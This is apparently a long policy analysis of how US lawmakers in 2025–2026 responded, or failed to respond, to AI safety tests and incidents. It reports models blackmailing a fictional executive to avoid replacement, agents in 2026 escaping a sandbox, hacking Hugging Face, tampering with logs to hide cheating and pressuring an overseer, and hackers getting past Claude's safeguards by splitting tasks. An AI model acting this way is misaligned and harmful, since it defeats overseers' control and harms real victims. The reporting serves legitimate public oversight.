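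The week S. 2938 was introduced, two senior Republican senators sent letters to OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet and Character.AI. Bloomberg Government's *Senate GOP Escalates Probe Into AI Companies Over Youth Safety* (2025) reported that the senators asked about age checks, human auditing and safety incidents.

On 28 October, Hawley and Blumenthal, the sponsors of S. 2938, announced another bill with Britt and Chris Murphy of Connecticut. It would ban AI companions for children and require chatbot companies to verify users' ages. Companies could face criminal penalties if they allowed chatbots to solicit sexual conversations with children or encourage them to hurt themselves. Roll Call's *Senators unveil bipartisan chatbot child safety bill* (2025) described the senators as alarmed by stories of minors who had died by suicide after using chatbots.

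Hawley and Blumenthal left blackmail out of their case for federal testing in S. 2938. A dislike of vivid examples does not explain the omission, because a month later they built another bill around distressing cases. They may have thought that a threat to a fictional executive would persuade fewer people than the death of a real child.

### The letters to eight companies

On 16 December Britt and Schatz wrote to OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Luka, Character.AI and xAI. James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, also signed. The senators asked for timely and consistent disclosures when companies release models, and for long-term research into how chatbots affect users' wellbeing, according to *U.S. Senators Katie Britt, Brian Schatz, Colleagues Press AI Companies to Improve* (Office of Senator Katie Britt, 2025).

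The senators' main evidence was again about children. The letter to OpenAI, which Senator Brian Schatz's office reproduced in *Schatz, Britt, Colleagues Press AI Companies To Commit To Timely, Consistent Safety*, cited chatbots that had engaged in suicidal fantasies with children, drafted suicide notes and explained how to self-harm. It also mentioned the danger of people misusing advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The body of the letter, before the list of questions, does not mention blackmail or models resisting replacement.

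This omission is more surprising than the others because the letter was mostly about system cards, and Anthropic had first reported the blackmail test in one. The senators compared system cards to nutrition labels and complained that companies could publish them after a product launch, fail to update them, and decide for themselves which releases were important enough to need one.

The senators also argued that companies that struggle with well-understood risks may not be able to manage more complex ones, and the blackmail test would have been an apt example of the latter. Citing it would also have shown what a candid system card can reveal, and made it easier to ask the other seven companies whether they had found anything similar. But the senators were writing on behalf of families deciding which chatbots were safe to use, and a test of an office email agent has little to do with that decision.

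If the companies had agreed to the request, the public might have learned about more results like Anthropic's. The senators asked for replies by 8 January 2026, but their letter could not compel anyone to answer.

### Fraud, finance and job losses

Hawley also wrote to Amodei on 11 December, this time with Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat. In their letter about fraud, Hassan and Hawley (2025) warned that criminals could use AI to write convincing scam messages "at an industrial scale" and to impersonate a victim's bank or relatives. The danger they described came from people misusing a model that followed instructions.

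The day before, J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen had submitted testimony to the House Financial Services Committee. In *From Principles to Policy*, Branch (2025) argued that the harms of AI were "no longer speculative" and listed deepfakes, discrimination, workplace surveillance and fraud. He didn't mention the blackmail tests, which would have fitted his argument badly. He was trying to show that AI was already hurting people, and Anthropic's researchers knew of no real case of such behavior.

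Branch's example of a model misbehaving was xAI's chatbot Grok, which had made antisemitic remarks in public and called itself "Mecha Hitler". The federal government had still arranged to buy access to it. This was better evidence for his purposes than a simulation, because anyone could check that it had happened.

Branch also attacked two bills to loosen regulation. The SANDBOX Act, introduced by Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, would let AI companies seek waivers from federal rules. A House bill from French Hill, who chaired the committee Branch was addressing, would let financial companies run "AI test projects" under alternative rules they proposed themselves. According to Branch, a project would be approved automatically if the regulator did not respond to the proposal within 120 days, with one extension allowed. These tests would try products on the market under fewer rules, whereas S. 2938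 would have the government examine a model before its release.

Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, was more worried than most of his colleagues about people losing control of AI. But his late 2025 newspaper article, *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, was mostly about billionaires' power, jobs, privacy, loneliness, data centres and robot soldiers. He mentioned the fear that a superintelligent AI could take control of the planet from people in the opening paragraph, but did not discuss it until the final question he raised. To support it, he cited a warning from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton that AI would eventually become smarter than people, and HAL, the computer that rebels against its crew in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

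HAL turns on the crew after learning that they plan to disconnect it, which is close to the plot of the lethal-action test. Sanders did not mention that researchers had recently put real models in a similar situation and that several let a fictional man die. He may not have known about the test, or may have preferred a story his readers would recognise. Krishnamoorthi had also used a film in June, opening with a clip from *The Matrix*, but he brought up the experiment later.

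Sanders did quote Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's warning about entry-level jobs, the same forecast that Crane appears to have used in September.

### Chinese hackers and Claude

The Anthropic research that received the most attention in Congress late in the year was about espionage. In November the company reported that hackers had used Claude Code, its programming tool, to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese Communist Party had sponsored the hackers.

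In a letter of 26 November, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) asked Anthropic to testify. Three weeks later Logan Graham, who leads the company's Frontier Red Team, appeared before two of the committee's subcommittees. The transcript, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026), contains his account of how hackers used Claude to carry out attacks. A person chose a target, and Claude explored its network, searched for weaknesses and tried to exploit them. People approved the most important steps, but Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the work. The hackers got around its safeguards by claiming to be running legitimate security tests and by splitting the job into pieces that looked harmless. Only a handful of the attacks succeeded, and Claude sometimes invented passwords or reported successes that had not happened.

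Josh Brecheen of Oklahoma, who chaired one of the subcommittees, said in his opening statement that "the proof of concept is there" and that more such attacks would follow. Bennie Thompson of Mississippi, the full committee's senior Democrat, cited the report in his written statement. Andy Ogles of Tennessee, the other subcommittee chairman, told the hearing, "If we don't get this right, we're screwed," according to *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*, an article from IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. None of the members' opening statements mentioned the blackmail tests.

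In the espionage case, people who wanted to do harm lied to the model to get its help, whereas nobody had asked for harm in the blackmail tests. Banning accounts and sharing intelligence about hackers can help with the first danger, but would not stop a model from threatening people while working for an honest customer.

Government testing could help with both, depending on what the government tests. Graham asked Congress to write CAISI's testing of "national security capabilities" into law. A capability test shows whether a model can do something, such as break into a computer network. The blackmail test examined whether a model would write a threatening email, which all of these models are able to do. Congress could pass the law Graham wanted without requiring tests of what models would do.

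Graham did not mention the blackmail results in his opening remarks, although in his written statement he listed increasing autonomy in AI models as one of his team's three main subjects. Clark had also left the results out of his written answers to the House in September. Members of Congress often depend on outsiders to warn them of dangers, and by the end of 2025 Anthropic was using its appearances before Congress to warn about a different danger.

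### What members and witnesses used as evidence

The table lists the main documents from September to December in date order, with witnesses in italics.

| Date in 2025 | Who | Main evidence or concern | What they asked for or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 September | Members of the Oversight subcommittee | Job losses, energy shortages, China | No common request |
| 17 September | *Hammond* | Rapid growth in AI capabilities | Monitoring of frontier models, research on control, chip controls |
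| Week of 29 September | Two Republican senators | Children's safety | Information from four companies |
| 28 October | Hawley, Blumenthal, Britt and Murphy | Suicides of minors | A ban on AI companions for children |
| 26 November | Homeland Security Committee | Espionage using Claude | Testimony from Anthropic |
| Late in the year | Sanders | Job forecasts, Hinton's warning | Action by Congress, with details to follow |
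| 10 December | *Branch* | Discrimination, fraud, Grok | Federal rules that leave state protections in place |
| 11 December | Hassan and Hawley | Scams written with AI | Wrote to AI companies |
| 16 December | Britt, Schatz, Lankford and Coons | Chatbots encouraging self-harm | Better safety disclosures from eight companies |
| 17 December | Members of the Homeland Security Committee | Espionage using Claude, other cyber threats | Stronger cyber defences |
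| 17 December | *Graham* | Espionage using Claude | Federal testing, sharing of intelligence on threats |

Some of these omissions mean little. A committee on financial services has no particular reason to discuss AI blackmail, and a committee on homeland security will naturally concentrate on foreign hackers. The September hearing, the letters about system cards and Sanders's article are better evidence that the blackmail results had not become a standard example in Congress, because each was about a subject that the results would have illustrated.

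Members mostly used evidence that involved real victims or a foreign enemy. That is a reasonable way to set priorities, since a death or a successful intrusion needs an immediate response. It works less well for dangers that researchers hope to find before anyone gets hurt, as the blackmail tests were meant to do.

### The AGI Safety Act

Krishnamoorthi was the member most likely to turn the tests into a bill, because he had raised the lethal-action test himself and was already working on the AGI Safety Act. He announced the act at the June hearing, according to the transcript from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, but no text or bill number is readily available. He may have renamed it, merged it with another proposal or dropped it.

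His short description can still be compared with S. 2938. He wanted artificial general intelligence (AGI) to follow human values and obey the laws that apply to people. Blackmail is a crime, so such a rule would cover it whether or not an open threat counts as "scheming". But the rule would apply only to AGI, and Claude Opus 4 would probably not have qualified. The bill would also have needed to specify who is responsible when an AI breaks the law and how to check that it follows human values.

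### A survey of members' public statements

An online post, *What Washington Says About AGI*, tried to summarise what every member of Congress had said about AI. For the post, one AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, searched the web for each member's statements. Another, GPT-4o, then scored how seriously the member took AGI, how worried they were about AI as a threat to humanity, and how much they focused on competition with China.

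The author concluded that roughly 20 members of Congress, about one in 25, took AGI seriously. The post names 21 (ten Democrats, ten Republicans and Sanders) and describes seven of them as mainly or entirely concerned with beating China. Claude found no substantial quotations about AI from another 151 members. Taking AGI seriously did not depend on party, but most of the members most worried about humanity's survival were Democrats.

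The post did not count references to the blackmail tests, and its list is a poor substitute for such a count. The list includes Krishnamoorthi but omits Dunn, the other member who raised the results in June. Claude may have missed Dunn's questions, or GPT-4o may have scored him low because he asked about a single experiment rather than AGI.

Some of the labels also look too simple. The post describes Burlison as concerned only about losing the race with China, yet in September he asked how to give AI human values and worried about AI using people's personal information against them. It describes Mace the same way, although she had asked Hammond what could go wrong with AI that builds its own successors.

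The author acknowledged that the scores were noisy and that at least one quotation in the data contained a minor mistake, though the author had checked all the quotations that appeared in the post. The author reduced the noise by averaging the scores GPT-4o might have given, weighted by how likely it was to give each one. If it was equally likely to answer 30 or 90, the member scored 60. Averaging cannot correct a score if the model misunderstood what a politician meant.

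The post claims that members who know the technology fear it, based on three Democrats: Bill Foster, a physicist who worked with neural networks in the 1990s; Ted Lieu, who has a computer science degree; and Don Beyer, who was studying for a master's degree in machine learning. Three examples are too few to support the claim, and the post does not say how many members with similar training are unconcerned.

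A reader who worked in policy added a more basic warning that public statements may not reveal what members believe or how they will vote. A politician can be sincerely concerned about a problem in public and still find a reason to oppose every bill that addresses it. The author published the quotations Claude had collected, so searching them for words such as "blackmail" and "shutdown" would be fairly easy, and would give a better idea than the scores do of how far the test results had spread.

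## What Congress voted on in 2025

On 1 July 2025 the Senate removed a moratorium on state AI laws from the budget bill. In December Congress passed a defence law that created a Pentagon committee to plan for AI more advanced than anything in use. The blackmail and self-preservation test results are more likely to have influenced the moratorium vote than the defence law, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had cited the blackmail test in a newspaper essay opposing the moratorium.

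### How the moratorium changed

The moratorium is older than the blackmail results. Cantwell (2025), in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, dates its approval by a House committee to 13 May 2025, nine days before Anthropic published the Claude Opus 4 system card. (Maria Cantwell of Washington was the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, which took up the provision after the House.)

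The central clause, as quoted by the law firm DLA Piper, barred states and local governments for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Before the floor vote, House Republicans limited the clause to systems that enter interstate commerce, which includes almost any commercial model, and exempted state laws with criminal penalties, IAPP reported. The clause would still have stopped a state from enforcing a civil law requiring developers to test their models for blackmail or resistance to shutdown.

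The House passed the budget bill by 215 votes to 214 on 22 May, the day the system card came out, so the test results are very unlikely to have affected that vote. Opposition was already forming in the Senate. Biometric Update's *Move in House to block state AI laws draws bipartisan fire* described a backlash that week from state governments, civil organisations and senators.

The Senate had to change the provision because its Byrd Rule bars a reconciliation bill from including provisions that do not affect the federal budget, and a ban on enforcing state laws has no obvious budgetary effect. Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, promised on 3 June to challenge the moratorium on those grounds, according to his office's *Markey Blasts Republican Efforts to Ban State AI Regulation* (2025). Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, tied the moratorium to federal money instead. Under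 the text released on 5 June, states would have to stop enforcing their AI laws for ten years to receive funds from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme, which helps states extend internet access.

By the end of June, Cruz had negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. The compromise, printed in the Congressional Record (2025), would have applied the moratorium for five years to states that accepted a share of $500 million in new broadband money. These states could still have enforced general laws on subjects such as deceptive business practices, children's online safety and the use of a person's name, voice or likeness, provided the laws did not put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

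The exemptions are a good guide to what the negotiators thought reluctant senators cared about. They covered state laws protecting children, consumers and performers, but not laws requiring tests of models for dangerous behaviour. The compromise did not allow such testing laws, because they would have applied specifically to AI and set performance or documentation requirements.

Cantwell also opposed the compromise. In a statement from the Senate Commerce Committee, she warned that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could force states to accept the deal or lose all their broadband funding. The text let his department take back existing grants from a state that accepted the new money and then broke the conditions, but it is less clear that the department could have punished a state that refused it.

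### Amodei's essay

The New York Times published Amodei's essay on 5 June, the same day the Senate text appeared. According to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*, he described the blackmail test of Anthropic's newest model and compared it to testing an aircraft in a wind tunnel.

The comparison is fair about the test's purpose but overstates its precision. Nobody can use a blackmail rate to calculate how an AI model will behave the way engineers use wind tunnel measurements to calculate how an aircraft will fly.

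Amodei used the test to argue for disclosure. The Hill's *Anthropic CEO* reported that he wanted the White House and Congress to agree on a national transparency standard. Congress could then use what developers disclosed about their testing to decide whether to do more.

He called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument", in a passage Quartz quoted. He thought AI could change the world fundamentally within two years, and that "in 10 years, all bets are off." Without a federal plan, he argued, the moratorium would leave the country with neither state laws nor a national policy.

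The blackmail test supports only part of this. It shows that testing can reveal behaviour a developer never intended, so the public has an interest in seeing the results. Amodei's objection to a ten-year ban depends on how fast AI is improving, and would have been just as strong if Claude had behaved perfectly. The test also has no bearing on whether the states or the federal government should make the rules.

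Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee quoted the essay's passage about speed in *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*. Whoever chose it evidently thought it would be more persuasive than the passage about blackmail. The document quotes nine organisations and Amodei, and none of the ten quotations mentions blackmail. The organisations' concerns included landlords' use of algorithms, children's privacy, discrimination and the loss of broadband money. Even Encode AI, which campaigns on AI safety, wrote about deepfake pornography and scams against older people.

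The essay may have mattered more because its author, who argued against the moratorium, headed a leading AI company. Supporters presented the moratorium as something American AI companies needed.

Reason was unconvinced by the essay. It answered Amodei's warning about biological weapons by arguing that knowledge has always been usable for good or harm, and that ultimately people use it. This argument is about misuse, so it doesn't address the blackmail test, in which nobody asked the model to threaten anyone.

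### The vote of 1 July

The compromise collapsed late on Monday 30 June. Blackburn now called its language "unacceptable" because it did less to let states protect children than the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill she had sponsored, News From The States reported. Cantwell had already attacked the clause about burdens, arguing in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing* that social media companies profit from getting children addicted to their products, so they would call any attempt to stop them an undue burden.

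Early on Tuesday, Cruz told the Senate that the deal would have passed easily if the other side had not backed out. He withdrew it and acknowledged that many of his colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter". He suggested that they use a voice vote, which does not record how each senator voted, to adopt Blackburn's amendment removing the whole provision. Blackburn asked for a recorded vote.

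The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision, according to the Congressional Record. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it. The Record lists the vote, the Senate's 363rd recorded vote of the year, under 30 June because the Senate had sat through the night.

Not all 99 senators who voted to remove the moratorium opposed preemption, since Cruz himself was among them. Once the compromise had failed and the outcome was clear, senators who supported preemption had little to gain from defending the moratorium. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, also argued that the vote did not show near-unanimous opposition to a ban on state AI laws. It blamed the provision's failure on how its sponsors had written it to satisfy the reconciliation rules.

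Republicans held 53 seats. In a close vote, even if all 47 Democrats and independents had voted to remove the moratorium, they would have needed four Republicans to reach a majority of 51. Blackburn was one, and News From The States named three others who seemed likely to oppose the moratorium: Josh Hawley, Jerry Moran of Kansas and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin. The blackmail results could have decided the outcome only by persuading one of these four or another Republican whose vote was in doubt.

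Blackburn gave different reasons. She told the Senate that Congress had shown it "cannot legislate on emerging technology". It had passed neither an online privacy law nor the NO FAKES Act, her bill against unauthorised digital copies of people's voices and likenesses. She said the states were the ones protecting children, entertainers and authors. In *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025), published by her office, she added that the moratorium could let large technology companies exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives".

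Hawley called the measure "bad" and "extremely broadly written", Whitford and Hughes (2025) reported on 12 June in *US senators criticize state AI law moratorium as negotiations continue*. Of the four, he seems the most likely to have been influenced by the tests, because three months later he introduced a bill on scheming and loss of control. But he didn't mention the tests in his interview about the measure. In *Inside Josh Hawley's anti-AI strategy* (Axios, January 2026), he urged Republicans to campaign on chatbots that harm children and on data centres' effect on electricity bills.

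Republicans were also under pressure from their own states. Axios (2025) reported that some valued their states' existing AI laws and disliked putting popular internet grants at risk. According to PBS, most Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, signed a letter to Congress opposing the moratorium. Parents whose children had died after online harms also asked senators to remove the moratorium. In her statement after the vote, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell spoke about consumer protection and gave robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars as examples.

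The timing also makes it unlikely that the blackmail test had a large influence on the vote. Senators from both parties were criticising the moratorium before Amodei's essay appeared. Blackburn and Cantwell denounced it at a joint press briefing on 18 June, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Senators Oppose 10-Year Ban on State AI Regulation* (2025). Anthropic published its study of 16 models two days later. The compromise then failed over children's safety. Amodei's description of the test may have made some senators more uneasy about AI, but the vote would almost certainly have gone the same way without it.

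The Senate passed the rest of the budget bill 51 to 50, with Vice President Vance breaking the tie. Inside Privacy reports that the House accepted the Senate's version on 3 July and President Trump signed it the next day.

### The Pentagon's committee on future AI

Congress had another chance to act on the tests in the fiscal 2026 NDAA, the annual defence bill, which became law on 18 December 2025. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the law, many of them meant to speed up the military's adoption of AI.

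Section 1535 comes closest to the subject of the tests. It requires the Secretary of Defense to set up an "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee" by 1 April 2026. The Deputy Secretary of Defense leads the committee jointly with the country's second-highest military officer, the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and its members include the deputy heads of the armed services. The committee must meet at least every three months and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. The section expires at the end of 2027. Its full text is in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, under the title *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025).

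The committee's main job is to prepare the Defense Department for AI systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including artificial general intelligence (AGI). It must write a policy for evaluating and adopting such systems and managing their risks. It must also forecast how the technology will develop, study how adversaries might use it, and plan defences. The law does not define AGI, as Lawfare pointed out.

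The section covers part of the idea of "loss of control" without using the phrase. The committee's strategy must include guardrails that preserve "appropriate human decision making" and prevent misuse. It must also assess how advanced AI would affect commanders, including people's ability to override the AI "through technical, policy, or other operational controls". People who cannot override an AI system have lost control of it in the ordinary sense, and a model that threatened an officer to prevent its replacement would be an obvious case for the committee to consider.

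Section 1535 does not require anyone to test a model. The guardrails need only preserve human decision-making "to the extent practical", and the committee could finish its report without finding out whether any model resists shutdown. The table compares the section with S. 2938, the testing bill Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September.

| | Section 1535 of the NDAA | S. 2938 |
|---|---|---|
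| Position at the end of 2025 | Law | In committee |
| Systems covered | Advanced AI that the Pentagon or its adversaries might use | Very large models built for commercial use |
| Testing | None required | Compulsory for developers |
| Keeping control of AI | A study of human override and guardrails | Data on the likelihood of loss-of-control scenarios |
| Deception by a model | Not mentioned | Included as "scheming behavior" |
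| Penalties | None | At least $1 million a day |

Two other provisions address related problems. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* summarises a requirement for a Pentagon team to assess the department's major AI systems by 2028. The assessment is compulsory but covers only AI that the government itself uses, so a company could still sell an untested model to everyone else. Section 6601 requires the National Security Agency's AI Security Center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states. That guidance concerns attacks on a model rather than the model's own behaviour, which was the problem in the blackmail test.

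Section 1535 closely resembles an earlier separate bill, S. 2604. A summary of that bill on the tracking site Congress Docket describes an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" with the same leaders, similar members and the same April deadline. S. 2604 also came before S. 2938, since the Senate numbers its bills in order. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) reported that House and Senate negotiators included the committee, under its vaguer name, in the compromise text they released on 7 December.

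Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that advocates AI safeguards and had welcomed S. 2938, said it had helped keep Section 1533 in the defence bill during the final negotiations.

Neither the text of Section 1535 nor the summary of S. 2604 mentions Anthropic, the blackmail tests or any other experiment. The technologies that the committee must follow include brain-inspired computing, cognitive science and new chip designs, which could affect when AGI arrives, but tracking them would not show how a model would treat the people in charge of it. The passage about overriding AI more likely comes from military policy, which has required human judgement over autonomous weapons' use of force since 2012. The people who drafted the section may well have known about the blackmail tests, but none of its wording can be traced to them.

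### Preemption returns

Supporters of preemption, backed by President Trump, tried to add a new moratorium to the same defence bill. On 20 November, Markey and Warren (2025) wrote to their fellow Democratic senators asking them to oppose any version of the NDAA that included one. They argued that a moratorium could stop states from protecting children, fighting deepfakes, slowing electricity price rises, preventing algorithmic discrimination and protecting workers. They did not mention AI systems that deceive people or resist shutdown.

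Markey and Elizabeth Warren, the other Massachusetts senator, told their colleagues that Democrats had "direct control" over whether the moratorium became law. Democrats were in a stronger position than in July because senators can filibuster the NDAA. Even if all 53 Republicans had supported the bill, they would have needed seven more votes to end a filibuster, and some Republicans opposed a moratorium. The NDAA became law without the moratorium.

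Trump had meanwhile acted on his own, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December. The order could not repeal state AI laws, but it put federal pressure on states that had them. AGORA's *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and a review to identify laws that make models give biased or untruthful answers. The order also directed agencies to restrict some federal funding for states that did not comply, including broadband money, which Cruz had tried to use in much the same way that summer.

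The order also directed the administration to work with Congress on a single national standard that would override conflicting state laws. According to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Executive Order on establishing the National Policy Framework* (2025), the standard was to protect children, respect copyright, prevent censorship and keep communities safe. A very broad reading of community safety could cover an AI that blackmails people, but the other three goals are much closer to the concerns that had defeated the moratorium.

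### The argument over acting early

Cruz saw the moratorium largely as a way to win the AI race with China. He told the Senate, without giving evidence, that "Communist China" wanted to beat the United States in AI and therefore hated his compromise. He also said that politicians such as California's governor, Gavin Newsom, opposed the compromise because they were eager to regulate AI aggressively, and that left-wing groups wanted to use state laws to "mandate woke AI".

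The White House started from a similar priority. The purpose section of its order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), links American leadership in AI to "national and economic security and dominance across many domains". In that section, Trump takes credit for revoking President Biden's "attempt to paralyze this industry" and for directing his administration to remove barriers to that leadership.

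Cruz did not mention the blackmail tests in his speech, and Trump's stated reasons did not depend on rejecting them. David Sacks, the President's AI adviser, attacked the research as contrived. But opponents of new rules also had arguments that did not require disputing the results. Developers could work on the problem without a law, and rules written around the models of 2025 might soon be out of date, while the costs to American companies would begin immediately. On this view, the test results justified more research but not a slower pace than China's.

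There is also a good practical case against leaving the matter to the states. Developers generally release the same model nationwide, so a company might have to satisfy dozens of different testing laws, and the strictest large state could in effect set national policy. Amodei accepted part of this argument. He wanted a national standard and thought any state laws should not be "overly prescriptive or burdensome". Clark had also told the June hearing that a federal framework would be ideal.

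Much of the dispute was about timing. Cruz wanted to suspend state laws while Congress decided what, if anything, should replace them. Blackburn did not reject preemption, but she wanted Congress to pass laws protecting children and privacy first. Markey and Warren warned against giving the industry "a multi-year holiday from state oversight".

Those who wanted safeguards before a moratorium had the stronger argument. Congress had passed very little AI regulation, as Blackburn said, so there was a real risk that a temporary gap would last for years. A moratorium would also have reduced the pressure for a federal law. Companies facing many different state laws have a reason to support a single federal one, and they would lose much of that reason if Congress suspended the state laws without getting anything in return.

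Competition with China is a better argument against expensive or slow rules than against all rules. A developer could lose its lead while waiting months for a government licence. Publishing a testing policy and the main results would be much less of a burden, and Anthropic was already doing it voluntarily. Companies in a race also have a reason to cut testing short, which makes them more likely to release a model with faults they haven't found.

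## What happened to the proposals in 2026

S. 2938, the Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill, made no visible progress in 2026, although by the autumn its sponsors had much stronger evidence for it than when they introduced it. In July OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers. Members of Congress responded with letters, hearings and several new bills. They cited the break-ins and warnings from AI companies' own staff, and largely stopped citing the blackmail tests.

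### S. 2938 in the Commerce Committee

In June 2026, LegisLetter still listed the bill's referral to the Commerce Committee on 29 September 2025 as its latest action. The bill had gained a co-sponsor in March 2026, Marsha Blackburn, who had withdrawn from the moratorium compromise in the summer of 2025. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) suggested that her influence as a subcommittee chair might be enough to get the bill considered, but warned that the AI industry's opposition could still stop it.

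Ted Cruz, who had led the Senate effort to pass the moratorium, chaired the full committee. In September 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal were still asking for a vote, and there is no sign that the committee held a markup. Hawley chaired a subcommittee of the Homeland Security Committee, which he could use to investigate AI companies and hold hearings, but not to mark up a bill before Cruz's committee.

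### Agents break into real systems

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models and code. According to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026), Chris Painter, president of the research group METR, later told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity test. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. The agents had found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide it, partly by interfering with logs.

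Anthropic reported three break-ins of its own on 30 July, the earliest from April. Its models had attacked real organisations during tests run by an outside evaluator, Irregular. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the test environment connected. Five days later the UK AI Security Institute reported that agents using Anthropic's Mythos 5 model had tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and had created fake online profiles to pressure the person overseeing it.

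That last incident is the closest to the blackmail tests, because the model pressured a real person who stood in its way. But the model was trying to complete a test, and it had no secret to exploit and faced no threat of replacement.

Critics of the blackmail research had said that nobody had seen such behaviour outside the laboratory. The 2026 incidents weaken that objection because the victims were real and had not agreed to take part. The objection still partly holds, since all the incidents began in tests and Anthropic's models were running without the safeguards it applies to public versions.

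About a week after OpenAI's disclosure, Maria Cantwell told a Senate hearing that one of the company's models "broke out of the sandbox" (its sealed-off test environment) and attacked Hugging Face. She used the incident to discuss the need for strong federal testing, according to the Senate Commerce Committee.

### The House Democrats' letters

On 10 August, House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas and Doris Matsui of California wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic. The letter to OpenAI had 29 signatures and the letter to Anthropic had 22, according to *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (Rozen, 2026).

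The House Democrats' letter to Anthropic, published by the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026), contains 17 questions. It does not mention the blackmail tests, but several questions cover related topics. The members asked whether the models' written reasoning mentioned hiding their activity or "avoiding detection or shutdown". They also asked which of Anthropic's internal systems a model could use to influence the training or safety testing of a future model. Jack Clark had raised much the same danger with Nathaniel Moran in June 2025, using an AI that occasionally blackmails people as his example.

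Anthropic had classified the break-ins as operational failures rather than alignment failures because, it said, the models believed their internet access was simulated. In one question, the members pointed out that this explanation seemed to rest on what the models wrote in their reasoning, and that Anthropic's own research had found such reasoning often leaves out what drives a model's behaviour. They asked whether the company had checked the explanation in any other way.

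The same objection applies to Anthropic's 2025 comparison of "real" and "test" runs, which also depended on what the model had written. Anthropic's explanation of the 2026 break-ins, if right, is not very reassuring, because a model that wrongly thinks it is in a simulation can do real damage. Whether a model is only playing along with a scenario therefore matters less than critics of the blackmail tests supposed.

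Ro Khanna was the only member from the June 2025 hearing who signed the letter to Anthropic. At the hearing, he had asked Clark whether some testing should be mandatory. Raja Krishnamoorthi, who had raised the lethal-action test, did not sign.

### Staff warnings and a request for a vote

In September, Jacob Coxon, who had quit Anthropic after four months, wrote that "the people building AI earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Two current Anthropic employees, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed that AI could cause human extinction. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress then called for urgent action.

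Hubinger had co-written the 2025 blackmail study, but his opinion about extinction apparently alarmed more members in a week than the study had in a year. A short warning from an insider is easier to repeat than an experiment, and Coxon was hard to dismiss as a salesman because he had given up his shares in the company to give his warning. An opinion is weaker evidence in one respect, though, because other researchers can only decide how far to trust it, whereas they can rerun an experiment and argue about its design. One senior Democrat, speaking anonymously, told Solender that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility.

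Hawley used both kinds of evidence when he began investigating OpenAI that week. According to CyberScoop, he promised to look into the Hugging Face breach "along with growing allegations of the existential risk of new AI products". His letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, cited the Anthropic researchers' warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026).

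Blumenthal also wrote to Altman that month. He described agents that worried about being caught and planned to "sacrifice" themselves as decoys, and he cited nearly 20,000 messages that researchers had found on an abandoned German website. In the letter, which appears in his office's *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman*, he concluded that the affair showed the need for "vigorous, mandatory independent auditing and oversight," which S. 2938 would require. His office called the breach a loss-of-control scenario, a term the bill also uses. No member is known to have used the blackmail tests to argue for a specific bill, as Blumenthal did with the breach.

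The breach also fits the bill's definitions better than the blackmail tests do. The bill defines scheming as deceiving operators. Agents that tamper with logs to hide their cheating do this, whereas the blackmail threats were made openly.

It is less clear that S. 2938 would have prevented the breach. The bill would make developers take part in federal testing before they release a model, but OpenAI's agents escaped during a test inside the company. The bill would also lead to more tests of dangerous models, and the British case shows that government testers can have accidents too. The bill would have been more useful after the breach. Blumenthal complained that OpenAI had reportedly limited outside auditors to one week of data. He could only ask for more, but the Energy Department could probably have demanded it under the bill.

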